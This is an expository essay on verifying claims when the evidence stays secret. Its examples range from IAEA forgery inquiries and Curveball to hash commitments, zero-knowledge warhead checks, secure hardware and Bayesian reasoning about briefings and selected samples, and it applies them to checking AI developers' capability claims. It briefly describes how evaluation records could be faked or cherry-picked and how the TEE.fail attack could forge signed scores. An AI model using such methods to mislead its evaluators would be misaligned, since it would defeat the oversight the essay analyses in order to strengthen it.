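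Porter also wrote about a May 2003 letter from an engineering firm to Kimia Maadan. Handwritten notes on it seemed to connect the company with the missile project, but according to IPS, Iran gave the IAEA evidence that someone else had added them. If Iran was right, the letter had a genuine origin but had lost its integrity. Inspectors can't tell from a copy whether the typing or the handwriting came later. They might be able to tell from the original, which is one reason the IAEA's request for the Kimia Maadan originals mattered.

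Common Dreams (2009) reported a long struggle between two IAEA departments over whether the documents in the file were genuine. The Institute for Science and International Security (2009) published extracts from an internal paper that gave the more confident view, describing the information as detailed, generally consistent and drawn from multiple sources.

### How the IAEA cross-checked the file

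In November 2011 the IAEA set out its reasons in an annex to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2011). It called the information behind its concerns "overall, credible", but did not declare the file authentic. Its judgment was about the evidence as a whole and could still hold if one document were found to be forged.

The IAEA had met several times with the state that supplied the file, to ask what forensic tests it had done and where the information came from. The annex does not give the answers. More than ten other states had also supplied information, including financial records, details of travel and purchases, and documents about safety arrangements and the making of explosive parts. The IAEA added its own interviews, satellite pictures and searches of published research, and what Iran had admitted. It judged that all of this agreed on the technical content, the people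 and organisations involved, and the dates.

How much such agreement is worth depends on who could have arranged it. The annex has examples of very different strength:

- Iran told the IAEA in 2008 that it had developed fast detonators of a type that the file described, and two Iranian researchers had presented a paper on them in 2005. The states that supplied the file did not control either source. But Iran said that the detonators were for civil and conventional military use, so this confirmed that the work existed and left its purpose open.
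- The size of an explosive system in information from one state matched the space that the file gave for the missile's payload. This is weaker, because a competent forger would have made the numbers match.
- The IAEA had strong indications that a foreign expert had helped Iran with its explosives work. It confirmed by three separate routes, one of them the expert himself, that he had been in Iran from about 1996 to 2002. That established where he was. His stated reason for being there was to help make tiny industrial diamonds, and the annex relies partly on a member state for his background in nuclear weapons.

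IPS's *History of Key Document in IAEA Probe Suggests Israeli Forgery* (2014) argued that a document about explosives experiments was connected to Iran only by an official story about a foreign scientist, and that this story was full of suspicious coincidences. It also argued that the document appeared at a suspiciously convenient time for Israel, in early 2008, when Israel was disputing an American intelligence estimate on Iran. Timing and motive are reasons to check a document more carefully, but they cannot show that it is forged.

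A more general weakness is that the annex calls its sources independent but names none of the ten or more states that contributed, so a reader cannot tell whether some of them passed on information from a common source, as France and the United States had done with the Niger papers. The IAEA was better able to judge this, and the variety of the material makes a single source less likely, though outsiders cannot know how much less.

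The annex includes an example of independent confirmation, a 15-page document about shaping uranium metal. Iran admitted having the document, which it had received from a nuclear smuggling network and said it had not asked for. The IAEA asked Pakistan, which confirmed that an identical document existed there, so no one had to rely on an intelligence service for the document's origin.

The annex also specifies how the IAEA had seen each item. The IAEA writes that it could "examine directly" some information about uranium experiments, and that a member state gave its experts "access" to files from the smugglers' computers. But the IAEA was "shown" the documents that connected the uranium project with the missile project. This connection mattered because without it, Iran might have been studying uranium and redesigning a missile for unrelated reasons. In 2008 the IAEA had been unable to demonstrate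 the connection to Iran. A reader who trusts the annex as a whole should therefore give this part somewhat less weight, unless the IAEA could test those documents in ways the annex does not describe.

### The Iranian nuclear archive

The IAEA (2015) issued its final assessment of these questions in December 2015, as part of the international agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. It concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 but had not got further than feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

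In April 2018 Israel announced that its agents had taken part of Iran's nuclear archive from a warehouse in Tehran. They took about 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files, which Israeli officials estimated to be a fifth of the archive. In January 2019, six researchers from the Belfer Center, a policy institute at Harvard, went to Israel for a briefing from senior intelligence officials. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes what the researchers saw. The officials summarised their conclusions, showed copies of some documents and photographs along with a few originals, and gave the group copies of a selection. They had blurred the classified details of weapon designs.

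The group acknowledged that it had no expert in authentication and nobody who read Farsi, the language of many of the documents. It said it could not validate the material with certainty or judge whether other parts of the archive contained innocent explanations for some of the activities. Iran denied that the archive was real and called the idea that it would leave sensitive information in a random warehouse "laughably absurd".

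Arnold and colleagues still found the case for the archive's authenticity convincing, because the documents they received were broad and detailed and fitted the public record of Iran's programme. The fit with the public record is the weaker reason, because a forger could also read that record, including the IAEA's 2011 annex, and would make the forgeries agree with it. Unpublished details that inspectors could later confirm on site would be better evidence.

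The group's report also mentions, without using it as an argument for authenticity, that Israel gave everything it had taken to the IAEA, the United States, Britain and France. Experts in four places could then search 110,000 items for a wrong name or an impossible date. A government that had forged the archive would have taken a large risk by sharing all of it, but almost no risk by showing selected pages to six visitors who could not read most of them. The wider distribution therefore supports the archive's authenticity more than the visit does, although the group understood in 2019 that the IAEA and the US government were still checking the material.

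The group's caution about authenticity weakened as its conclusions were repeated. Early in their report, Arnold and colleagues write that "if the archive documents are authentic", they settle whether Iran's leaders intended to build nuclear weapons. Three pages later, the group states flatly that the IAEA's final assessment of 2015 "was not correct", because the documents, "as presented and assessed by Israeli officials", appear to show a finished weapon design. On its web page for the report, the Belfer Center says that the documents "confirm" the decision to build weapons, with no condition attached. The Belfer Center's *Commentary on “The Iran Nuclear Archive”* calls the report a "valuable fact check" on the Israeli prime minister's claims about the archive. The visit was a useful check on whether his account matched the documents he had chosen to rely on, but it did not check whether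 those documents were genuine, and people who read only the web page would not have known that.

### What a viewing or a briefing takes away

Across the four cases, inspectors examined originals or traced who had held the evidence, looked for details a forger would get wrong, sought the same facts from sources the supplier did not control, and asked the accused party to respond. Each method needs a different kind of access.

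| Method | With a copy to keep | In a supervised viewing | In a briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examine the original | Only if the holder also produces it | Yes, if the holder brings it and allows the right equipment | No |
| Trace who held it | Yes, if the custody records come with it | Yes, if the inspector may read the custody records | Only by asking the holder |
| Look for a forger's errors | Yes, with time and reference material | Partly, within the hours and notes allowed | Hardly at all |
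| Find independent sources | Yes | Yes, if the inspector may write down names and dates | Only for the facts that the holder mentions |
| Let the accused party respond | Yes, if the inspector may pass it on | Only to the inspector's description | Only to a summary |

For most of these purposes, a copy is more useful than a viewing of the original, but an original can contain evidence that a scan doesn't capture. An expert might learn more from one afternoon with an original than a layperson would from a thousand scans. The Belfer group saw a few originals but had nobody who could use this additional evidence.

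The loss is easy to underestimate because evidence that passes a weak test looks the same as evidence that passes a strong one. If genuine documents always pass and an inspector's checks would expose nine forgeries in ten, passing those checks multiplies the odds that a document is genuine by ten. If a briefing would expose only one forgery in twenty, passing multiplies the odds by about 1.05. An inspector who truthfully reports after a briefing that she "saw no sign of forgery" may therefore have given her audience almost no evidence that the documents are genuine.

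Finding independent sources is the method least affected by restricted access, because the inspector needs to take only a few facts out of the room. She might note the date of a meeting, the serial number of a machine or the name of a supplier, and then ask somebody else about it. Restrictions on notes can therefore do more damage than restrictions on copies. The rules for inspecting Microsoft's training data let the newspapers' experts take away counts and match scores, but a similar rule in a forgery inquiry would stop an inspector from checking a minister's dates in office.

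Some of these methods work poorly on an AI developer's evidence. A transcript of a model at work is plain text, so there is no paper or ink to examine, and a language model could write a convincing fake in seconds. The developer also owns the records of when and how its systems created the file, so evaluators who check transcripts inside AI companies need access to more than the text. A cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a document's content without revealing it, can prove that nobody has changed a log since the code was published, but not that the log was genuine then.

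Capability claims also usually lack an accused party. Iraq, Niger and Iran had strong reasons to look for mistakes in the documents against them, but when a developer exaggerates what its model can do, no opponent has the records to contradict it. The nearest substitute is an outsider who would have a record of the same event. If a developer says that its model found a flaw in a piece of software, the software's maker can confirm when it received the report and whether the flaw was real. If the developer says that a run took three days on rented computers, the company that owns the computers can check the claim against its bill.

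## Technical methods that prove a fact while keeping the evidence secret

The holder of a secret document, object or model can sometimes prove one fact about it without showing it to anyone, even an inspector. The audience then relies less on the holder's word and more on something narrower, such as a mathematical function, a measuring device or a chip.

### Cryptographic commitments

A cryptographic commitment lets someone prove later that they had a particular document by a particular date. It uses a *hash function*, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. Anyone can quickly compute a file's hash, but with a good hash function, nobody can feasibly recover the file from its hash or find two files with the same hash.

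Suppose a developer tests a model on 50 hacking tasks on 1 March. The developer wants to keep the score secret until June and then prove that it hasn't altered the record.

1. The developer writes "Model M solved 12 of 50 tasks".
2. It adds a long random number.
3. It computes the hash of the sentence and the number together, and publishes only the hash.
4. In June it publishes the sentence and the random number.
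5. Anyone can now recompute the hash and compare it with the one from March.

The random number is needed because short documents are easy to guess. Without it, a competitor who knew the likely wording could hash all 51 versions, from "0 of 50" to "50 of 50", and see which one matched. The documentation for the metamorphic_log software library, *MetamorphicLog.Commitment*, specifies a 32-byte random value, which has far more possible values than anyone could try.

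If the hashes match in June, the developer had that exact sentence on 1 March. The sentence could still be false, so the match does not prove that the model solved 12 tasks. The developer could also have published 51 hashes in March, one for each possible score, and in June revealed only the sentence behind the hash that suited it. The audience can detect this only if all the hashes are on one public list from which the developer can't delete any, so that people can count the hashes whose sentences it never revealed.

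The date attached to a hash is only as reliable as the outsiders who recorded it. Posting a hash and a date on the holder's own website doesn't prove that the hash existed on that date unless somebody else saw it at the time.

A holder with many records can also reveal a random sample of them. In a draft specification called nocherry, the holder first publishes the hashes of all its records, and random numbers from an outside source then determine which ones it must reveal. The holder can't tidy up just those records beforehand, because it doesn't know which they will be. But it can still leave its worst test runs out of the published hashes.

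The remaining technical assumption, that the hash function is secure, is the least worrying. Anthropic, for example, used SHA-3, a public standard that cryptographers have studied for years. *Machine-Checked Proofs for Cryptographic Standards*, by Almeida, Baritel-Ruet and colleagues, presents computer-checked proofs about SHA-3's design and about a program that computes it.

### Anthropic's commitments to secret software flaws

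In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Publishing the details before the software's makers fixed the flaws would have helped attackers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) acknowledged that withholding the details made some of their claims hard to verify, and published 15 hashes. Seven were of written reports and eight of *proofs of concept*, programs that demonstrate an attack. They covered, among other things, web browsers, a phone's lock screen and the Linux operating system.

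Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with the document behind it within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the software's maker. They conceded in a footnote that the files "could be empty", because a hash does not prove that a file has any content. Anthropic still listed all 15 hashes on 17 July. This did not break the promise, because even the document for a flaw reported on the day of the announcement would not have been due until 20 August. An outsider cannot work out each deadline without the reporting dates.

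On 22 May Anthropic published a much larger list of commitments. A post to a security mailing list the next day, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), is outside evidence that the list was online by then. Each entry is the hash of a record of one flaw. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the record includes the name of the software, the location of the flaw, a description, steps to reproduce it, and the hash of the proof-of-concept attack program. Anthropic can therefore reveal the record without releasing the program, and the program's hash still commits the company to one version of it. Anthropic doesn't mention adding a random number before hashing the record, but a long technical description is much harder to guess than a test score.

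Anthropic has opened only a small share of the ledger. In June, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported 27 findings that were public and fixed. Ten others were still secret after the 90-day deadline in Anthropic's disclosure policy, though the policy allows exceptions. By September, 202 of 2,736 entries, or about 7%, were public and fixed, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. On 2 November the ledger had 7,349 entries, but Anthropic (2026) did not say how many it had opened.

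The dates in the ledger are weak evidence. Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records, and says this date can be earlier than the day it computed the hash or first listed the entry. One opened entry, Anthropic's *ANT-2026-BH289AV8 · c-blosc2* (2026), concerns a flaw in a data-compression library. Anthropic reported the flaw on 27 March, and the fix came out the same day. The commitment is dated 9 April, and the ledger went online six weeks later. By then, anyone who had read the fix could have written a similar record, so the hash cannot show that Anthropic found the flaw first. The March report would be much better evidence, if the library's maintainers still have it.

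Withdrawn entries are another difficulty. Garrity counted 245 of them in September, more than the 202 fixed findings. Anthropic never removes a hash, but if it withdraws an entry before opening it, the public sees only the hash and the date. Many withdrawals may be harmless, since editing a record creates a new entry and retires the old one, but others may conceal false alarms. Outsiders can still count the withdrawals, which they could not have done if Anthropic had published only the hashes of its successes.

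The ledger is most useful for holding Anthropic to its model's original judgments. Each record includes the severity rating that Claude gave the flaw, so if an outsider saved the hash before the maintainers gave their own rating, Anthropic cannot later change Claude's rating to match. This matters because the ratings often differ. According to Garrity, among the findings that both had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human* (2026) reported that outside scoring confirmed only one of eight "critical" ratings.

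People have to test the flaws separately to establish whether they are real. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94% of those reviewed. In June, Schneier (2026) objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic was withholding details and asking the public to trust it. The hashes only partly answer his objection, because they add no evidence about a flaw until Anthropic reveals what was hashed.

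### Comparing warheads without measuring them

A *zero-knowledge proof* is a procedure that convinces someone that a claim is true and reveals nothing else. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s for digital data. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version in *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A future disarmament treaty might require inspectors to confirm that an object waiting to be dismantled is a real nuclear warhead, but the host state can't let them measure it because the measurements would reveal its design.

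The method compares a test object with a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A beam of neutrons passes through each object and hits a grid of detectors behind it. Fewer neutrons get through the dense parts, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside. To prevent this, the host loads the detectors in advance with a "negative" of the picture. Slides by Glaser and Goldston (2015) set out the steps:

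1. The host secretly preloads two grids of detectors with the negative of the reference warhead.
2. The inspector chooses at random which grid goes behind the reference warhead and which behind the test object.
3. After the exposure, the inspector reads the total on every detector. If the objects match, all the totals are the same, apart from random variation.

Glaser and Goldston used a total of 5,000 neutrons per detector in their simulations. The host preloads 3,800 if 1,200 would reach the detector through a dense part, and 900 if 4,100 would reach it through a thin part. Both detectors end up at about 5,000, so the inspector can't tell which part was dense. But if someone has replaced the dense part with something lighter and 1,700 neutrons get through, that detector ends up at 5,500. Random variation is only about 70, so the extra 500 is obvious.

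The preload must also vary randomly. If the host always loaded exactly 3,800, only the number of neutrons from the beam would vary, and the inspector could estimate that number from how much the totals scattered over repeated trials.

The inspector's random choice stops the host from cheating. A host with a fake warhead could prepare one grid to match it, so that the fake gives a flat result. But half the time the inspector would put that grid behind the real warhead, and neither result would be flat. A cheating host would have a 1 in 32 chance of passing five rounds. Glaser and Goldston put the inspector's confidence at 50% after one round and 95% after five.

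A match proves only that the two objects are alike. If the reference warhead is a fake, an identical fake will pass every round. The inspectors therefore need another reason to trust the reference warhead, such as having picked it themselves from a missile on active duty, where a state would be unlikely to keep a fake.

Sébastien Philippe and colleagues later tested the idea experimentally. According to Cosmos' *Fake nuclear warheads exposed with neutron imaging*, they showed that they could compare objects without revealing sensitive information about them. The experiment supports the physics, but it used metal blocks instead of warheads, so it provides little evidence of how the method would work at a weapons site where the host had reasons to cheat.

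### Trusting the measuring equipment

An older solution is to measure the warhead fully and put an *information barrier* between the instrument and the inspector. The barrier is a sealed computer that analyses the data and shows only a green or a red light. The host needs to check that the computer doesn't store or transmit the secret data, which is called *certification*. The inspector needs to check that the green light isn't wired to come on regardless of the data, which is called *authentication*, here of equipment rather than documents.

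The inspector's need to trust the measuring machine conflicts with the host's need to protect its secrets. The inspector would like to take the machine apart after the measurement, but by then it may contain secrets. If the host supplies the machine, as it would like to, the inspector has to worry about hidden switches. *Resolving the Information Barrier Dilemma* (Philippe, Glaser and colleagues, 2014) treats this conflict as a central obstacle to verification. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston) argues that information barriers make inspection systems much more complicated, and therefore harder for both the inspector and the host to check.

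In the preloaded method, the instrument never holds the secret picture separately from the preloaded negative, and the detectors need no electronics. They can be tubes of gel in which neutrons leave visible bubbles for the inspector to count. This removes most of the places where someone could hide a transmitter or a false result. The host still has to trust that the inspector can't read a grid before the exposure, since the negative would reveal the design.

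Random choice also helps with equipment. Suppose the host supplies ten identical machines, and the inspector picks one for the measurement and takes the other nine apart. A host that rigged one machine would have a one-in-ten chance of it being used, and a host that rigged several would almost certainly be caught. The two sides can also design the equipment together. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, an article from the American Physical Society, reports the argument that inspectors can more easily confirm a simple device is the right one if they already know what it should look like.

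AI evaluators have the same problem with software. If an evaluator brings her own test program, the developer will worry that it could copy the model. If the developer supplies the program, the evaluator will worry that it could report a false score or run a different model.

### Proving a benchmark score

A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a secret model got a certain score on a test:

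1. The developer publishes a hash of the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves.
2. The evaluator then supplies the test questions and the scoring rule.
3. The developer runs the model and keeps every intermediate result.
4. Software turns the run into a very large set of equations that all hold only if every step of the calculation was correct. It then produces a short proof that they hold.
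5. Anyone can check the proof and learn the score, without learning the weights.

The order matters. Because the developer commits to the weights before it sees the questions, it can't train the model on them first.

One technical risk is a missing equation. If a step multiplies 3 by 4, an equation has to force the answer to be 12. If the programmers forget it, a dishonest developer can write 13 and still produce a valid proof. Ordinary tests may not catch this, because an honest run works without the equation. *Formally Verifying OpenVM's Keccak and SHA-2 Circuits* (Sun, 2026) describes how the makers of a zero-knowledge system addressed this risk by using Lean to prove that no necessary equation was missing for two kinds of hash. The Lean proof covers only the hashing, which is a small part of what a proof about a language model would involve.

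The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. In 2024 a system called zkLLM, from the University of Waterloo, needed up to 15 minutes to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, a test of 1,000 questions with one pass each would take about ten days. Faster methods and more machines would shorten this, but the leading models are much larger. The most informative tests also have a model work on a task for hours, which takes many passes.

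*Secure hardware* is faster, because it runs the model at close to normal speed. A secure processor keeps a program's memory encrypted, which is meant to stop even the computer's owner from reading it. After both sides check the hash of the test program, the developer loads its encrypted model and the evaluator loads her encrypted questions. The processor then runs the test and uses a key built into the chip to sign a statement giving the score and the hashes of the program, model and questions. Engineers also call this signed statement an attestation, but the chip produces it, whereas the attestations in earlier sections were a company's own unchecked statements. This also protects the evaluator, because the developer never sees her questions and can't train later models on them.

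The audience has to trust the chip's manufacturer and trust that nobody has extracted the key. The second assumption is weak when the developer owns the computer. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between processor and memory with equipment costing less than $1,000. They extracted signing keys from Intel and AMD systems, and a developer with such a key could sign any score it liked. The attack requires physical access to the machine, so it would be safer to run the test at a site the developer doesn't control, or to have inspectors watch the machine.

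Complete systems of this kind are at an early stage. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper on checking how AI computers are used, offers only a "first, high-level reference architecture". Its author asks readers to look for flaws in the design before anyone tries to break it in a laboratory.

Even a perfect proof of a score would leave most questions about what the score means unanswered. It would not show that the company sells the model it tested, unless customers could check which weights produced the answers they receive. A developer could also test twenty versions of a model and publish a proof only for the one with the most convenient score. A proof also can't make a poor test informative. It could have certified both the original 5% score on Meta's hacking tests and the 100% that other researchers later reached with better elicitation.

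### Machine-checked mathematics

A proof checker such as Lean takes a theorem and a proof, both written in a formal language, and checks that every step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. A small core program, the *kernel*, makes the final check, so a mistake elsewhere in the software should not let an invalid proof through. Lean also lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry" or add her own axioms, so reviewers need to check for both. They can do this by having Lean list every axiom the proof depends on.

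A reviewer who checks a proof with Lean doesn't need to trust the author or even understand the proof. Lean alone doesn't keep the proof secret, since whoever runs the checker needs a copy. But a developer could run Lean on secure hardware and publish only the theorem and the signed result. The audience would then know, to the extent that the hardware can be trusted, that a valid proof existed, without having seen it.

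The checker cannot verify that the formal theorem means what people think it means. A formula that looks right on paper may mean something different in code because of small conventions. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if the numbers are declared as natural numbers, which can't be negative, and dividing by zero also gives 0.

A bad definition can do more damage. Suppose a theorem states that every fluid flow of a certain type stays smooth forever. If the definition of that type contradicts itself, no flow fits it and the theorem is trivially true. Lean will accept the proof, which may be only a few lines long. To prevent this, mathematicians can prove that the definition includes the standard examples and excludes the standard counterexamples, or that it is equivalent to one written independently by someone else. The physicists who reviewed OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof did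 something similar by writing stronger tests to replace the company's theorem.

A developer that keeps a proof secret still has to publish the theorem and every definition it depends on. The theorem and definitions are usually much shorter than the proof, and they show what the developer has proved without revealing how. OpenAI published both for Navier–Stokes, along with the proof itself.

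## What can be inferred from a briefing or a selected sample

Most capability claims don't come with a formal proof that a computer can check in full. The inspector usually reads some of the records, or listens while the holder describes them, and has to judge the rest from that. What she can infer depends more on how she or the holder selected the material than on how impressive it looks.

### Random samples

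Suppose an archive holds N records, someone has altered d of them, and the inspector opens n at random. Her chance of opening at least one altered record is

1 − C(N−d, n) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The bottom of the fraction counts every sample she could have drawn, and the top counts the samples with no altered record in them.

If 91 of an archive's 1,300 transcripts (7%) are altered, a reviewer who opens transcripts at random needs to open 41 for a 95% chance of finding an altered one. She needs to open 267 if 13 are altered, and 1,235 if only one is. The size of the archive hardly affects the first figure, because she would need to open just 42 if 7% of a million transcripts were altered.

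A random sample with no faults supports claims about most of the records, but not all of them. As a rule of thumb, if n random records contain no fault, the inspector can be 95% confident that the fault rate is below about 3/n. An evaluator such as METR, a non-profit group that has worked from samples of AI companies' transcripts, would need about 300 fault-free transcripts to conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%. Even then, a single transcript outside the sample could disprove a claim that the model worked alone.

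The formula holds only if the inspector recognises every altered record she sees. If she recognises only half of them, she needs a sample about twice as large.

It also assumes that the holder has no say in which transcripts are drawn. A holder that picks the sample could show the inspector 1,209 of the 1,300 transcripts, or 93% of the archive, without including any of the 91 altered ones. A random sample of 41 contains about three altered transcripts on average, so even a holder that may only withdraw any three, perhaps for confidentiality, will escape detection about two times in three. The inspector should therefore count both withdrawn and substituted records as possible faults. The newspapers suing OpenAI say that substitutes made up 1.7 million of their 20 million sampled conversations.

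As in the nocherry scheme, the holder should fix a complete list of records before random numbers from an outside source determine the sample.

### Successes without the failures

A system that succeeds on 5% of tries has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 tries. A system that succeeds on 80% of tries is almost certain to do so. A recording of one success from 50 undisclosed tries therefore raises the odds that the system is the better one by a factor of only about 1.08. If the developer had announced a single try in advance and it had worked, the odds would have risen by a factor of 16 (0.80 divided by 0.05).

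Showing more successes doesn't help much if the developer can easily run more tries. Collecting ten successes from a system that succeeds 5% of the time takes about 200 tries on average, and a language model may get through those overnight. Someone who sees only the ten successes can't tell whether they came from 12 tries or 200 without knowing the total.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) shows how a buyer should interpret data that a salesman has selected. The salesman has N pieces of data about a product and can't lie about any of them, but the buyer has time to look at only k, so the salesman shows him the k best. The buyer should then assume that every piece he hasn't seen is no better than the worst one he was shown.

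The buyer has to know N, the number of runs, to use this rule well. Suppose a system's scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100 and its developer shows the best three. The third-best score will average about 50 if the developer ran the system five times and about 97 if it ran the system 100 times.

A result claim, such as that a model once broke into a server, doesn't depend on how many times the model tried. But a reader needs that number to judge how dangerous the model is.

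### How far a briefing moves belief

Under Bayes' rule, a piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a claim is true by the probability of getting that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is false.

Suppose an inspector thinks a claim is as likely to be true as false, and the developer would give her a favourable briefing 95% of the time if it is true and 80% of the time if it is false. A favourable briefing multiplies her odds by about 1.19, raising her belief from 50% to 54%. If she instead chooses the tests herself, and this cuts the chance of a favourable result for a false claim to 10% while leaving it at 95% for a true one, a favourable result multiplies her odds by 9.5 and raises her belief to about 90%.

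With the same made-up probabilities, the effect from other starting points would be:

| Belief beforehand | After a favourable briefing | After an unfavourable briefing | After her tests succeed | After her tests fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | 3% | 51% | 1% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% | 90% | 5% |
| 90% | 91% | 69% | 99% | 33% |

The 0.80 covers honest mistakes as well as lies. A company may sincerely believe a false claim because its scoring program has a bug, or because the engineer who had doubts wasn't at the meeting. An inspector who decides that the presenters are honest still hasn't ruled out a mistake. Nobody has measured these probabilities for AI companies, but she can still ask whether she would have heard a similar presentation if the claim were false.

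Bad news from a holder is more informative than good news, as the table's third column shows. An admission can be more informative still. Suppose a company would admit something damaging with probability 0.30 if it were true and 0.01 if it were not. The admission multiplies the odds that it is true by 30, even though the company has shown no records. This is a reason to believe OpenAI when it says it can't rule out that two mathematicians' de-identified data helped improve its models.

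### What silence means

A holder may also choose to show nothing. Milgrom's paper, which follows an argument by the economist Sanford Grossman, explains when the audience should then assume the worst.

Suppose many companies have test scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a higher score is better for the company. If the audience assumed that every silent company had scored 50, the average, then every company above 50 would publish. The rest would average 25, so every company above 25 would publish too. This continues until every company except the one with the worst score has a reason to publish. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

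Inferring that withheld results are unfavorable requires strong assumptions. Publishing must cost nothing, companies must be unable to publish false scores, and the audience must be able to tell when something is missing. Milgrom points out that the buyer in his model can in effect verify the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know," but outsiders can rarely verify that about an AI company.

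In 1985 the accounting scholar Ronald Dye analysed what happens when the audience doesn't know whether someone who stays silent has anything to disclose. Suppose that half of the companies never ran the test and can't prove that they didn't. A company with a bad score can hide among them by staying silent. In this example, every company that scored below about 41 stays silent, and the audience should expect the silent companies as a group to average about 41 too. About 29% of the silent companies are hiding a result. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* applies similar reasoning to witnesses, whose listeners may not know how much the witness knows.

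The excuse of not having run the test becomes less useful as testing becomes more common. If 90% of the companies ran the test, only those that scored below 24 would do better by staying silent, and if 99% ran it, only those that scored below 9 would. A public register of which tests each company has run would therefore make silence much more informative, even if the register contained no results.

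A company may also stay silent because publishing its score would harm it, for instance by giving away a trade secret. If that harm is equivalent to losing 20 points, every company scoring below 40 will stay silent, even though the audience knows that they all ran the test.

*Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025) models a sender who makes one public disclosure to many people, each of whom can pay to verify it. When verification gets cheaper, the sender's best disclosure becomes less informative, because strong public beliefs prompt more people to check. This result covers only what the sender discloses, so the audience could still be better off through its own checks.

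### Choosing what to check

An inspector with one afternoon can't check everything. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a very small version of this problem. A speaker asks a listener to accept a request, and whether it is justified depends on two facts. The speaker knows both, but the listener can check only one. Glazer and Rubinstein look for the rule about what to check and when to accept that gives the listener the best chance of deciding correctly.

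Suppose a model has two scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, and the developer's claim is justified if the scores add up to at least 100. If the inspector checks the first score and accepts the claim at 50 or more, she is wrong 25% of the time. If she lets the developer choose which score to show and keeps the threshold at 50, she is still wrong 25% of the time, and all her errors are accepting unjustified claims. If she lets the developer choose but raises the threshold to 67, she is wrong only about 17% of the time.

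Letting the holder choose what to show can be useful because the holder knows where its best evidence is, but the inspector has to hold that evidence to a higher standard. The benefit disappears as the archive grows. If an archive contains 50 independent scores, each equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, the best one is above 90 more than 99% of the time, so the inspector learns almost nothing about the other 49 from seeing a best score above 90.

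When the archive is large, a verifier does better to get the holder's whole account in writing before choosing which details to check. If the account has ten checkable details and three are false, checking four at random has an 83% chance of exposing at least one false detail. She can improve those odds by choosing details that a false account would probably get wrong.

If a verifier's own check is unreliable, the evidence holder's account may not help her at all. In *Information transmission in persuasion models with imperfect verification*, Silva (2024) found that whether a decision-maker gains from hearing an interested party depends on how her own imperfect signal relates to what that party knows. He argues, for example, that employees' appraisals of their own work are useful only in some circumstances.

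### The source called Curveball

In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies stated with "high confidence" that Iraq had biological weapons, relying largely on reports that it was making them in factories on trucks and railway wagons. After the 2003 invasion, American investigators found no evidence of such factories and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons soon after the 1991 Gulf War. The WMD Commission (2005), the presidential inquiry into American intelligence often called Silberman–Robb, traced the mistake mainly to one man.

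Curveball was the code name of an Iraqi engineer who had asked for asylum in Germany in 1999. German intelligence questioned him and shared the results with the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The Germans would not let the Americans question him. They said he would refuse to talk to Americans and spoke no English, but an American who met him briefly in May 2000 found his English excellent. *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007) reports that the Germans also withheld the original transcripts, so the CIA worked from DIA translations of German texts. Some of what he had said in English had been translated into German and then back into English.

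The DIA unit that handled Curveball's reports did not try to find out whether he was honest. It saw itself as a "conduit" and left that judgment to the analysts, who believed him because his reports were detailed, technically plausible and consistent with other intelligence. A CIA officer objected that the supporting evidence showed only that he had been to one of the places he described, not that he knew of any weapons work there. An engineer who had made up the weapons work could have passed the same checks, so passing them should have made his account only slightly more credible.

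A better check had already contradicted his account. In 2001 two foreign intelligence services noted that satellite pictures of one site showed a wall across the path he said the trucks used. The analysts set this aside and speculated that the wall was a temporary structure meant to deceive them.

CIA analysts also explained away failed searches, writing in a memorandum that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors indicated that the mobile factories were "well hidden". Suppose that each search had a 10% chance of finding the factories if they existed. Ten independent failures would multiply the odds that they existed by 0.9^10, or about 0.35, and reduce a belief of 90% to 76%. The failures were then a modest reason for doubt, but the analysts treated them as a sign of good hiding instead.

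The October estimate attributed the mobile factories to multiple sources. These were Curveball and three others, who gave one report each. The DIA had declared one of the three a fabricator in May 2002 but never recalled his report, and another took back his story after the war. If a good report is five times as likely when the factories exist as when they don't, four independent good reports would multiply the odds that they exist by 625. Without the fabricator, the figure is 125. If the ratio is only 1.5 for each of the remaining three sources, including Curveball, because people seeking asylum or influence have reasons to tell such stories, the figure falls to about 3.4. Curveball's hundred reports count as one source, as do the French and American reports about uranium, which both turned out to rest on the forged Niger papers.

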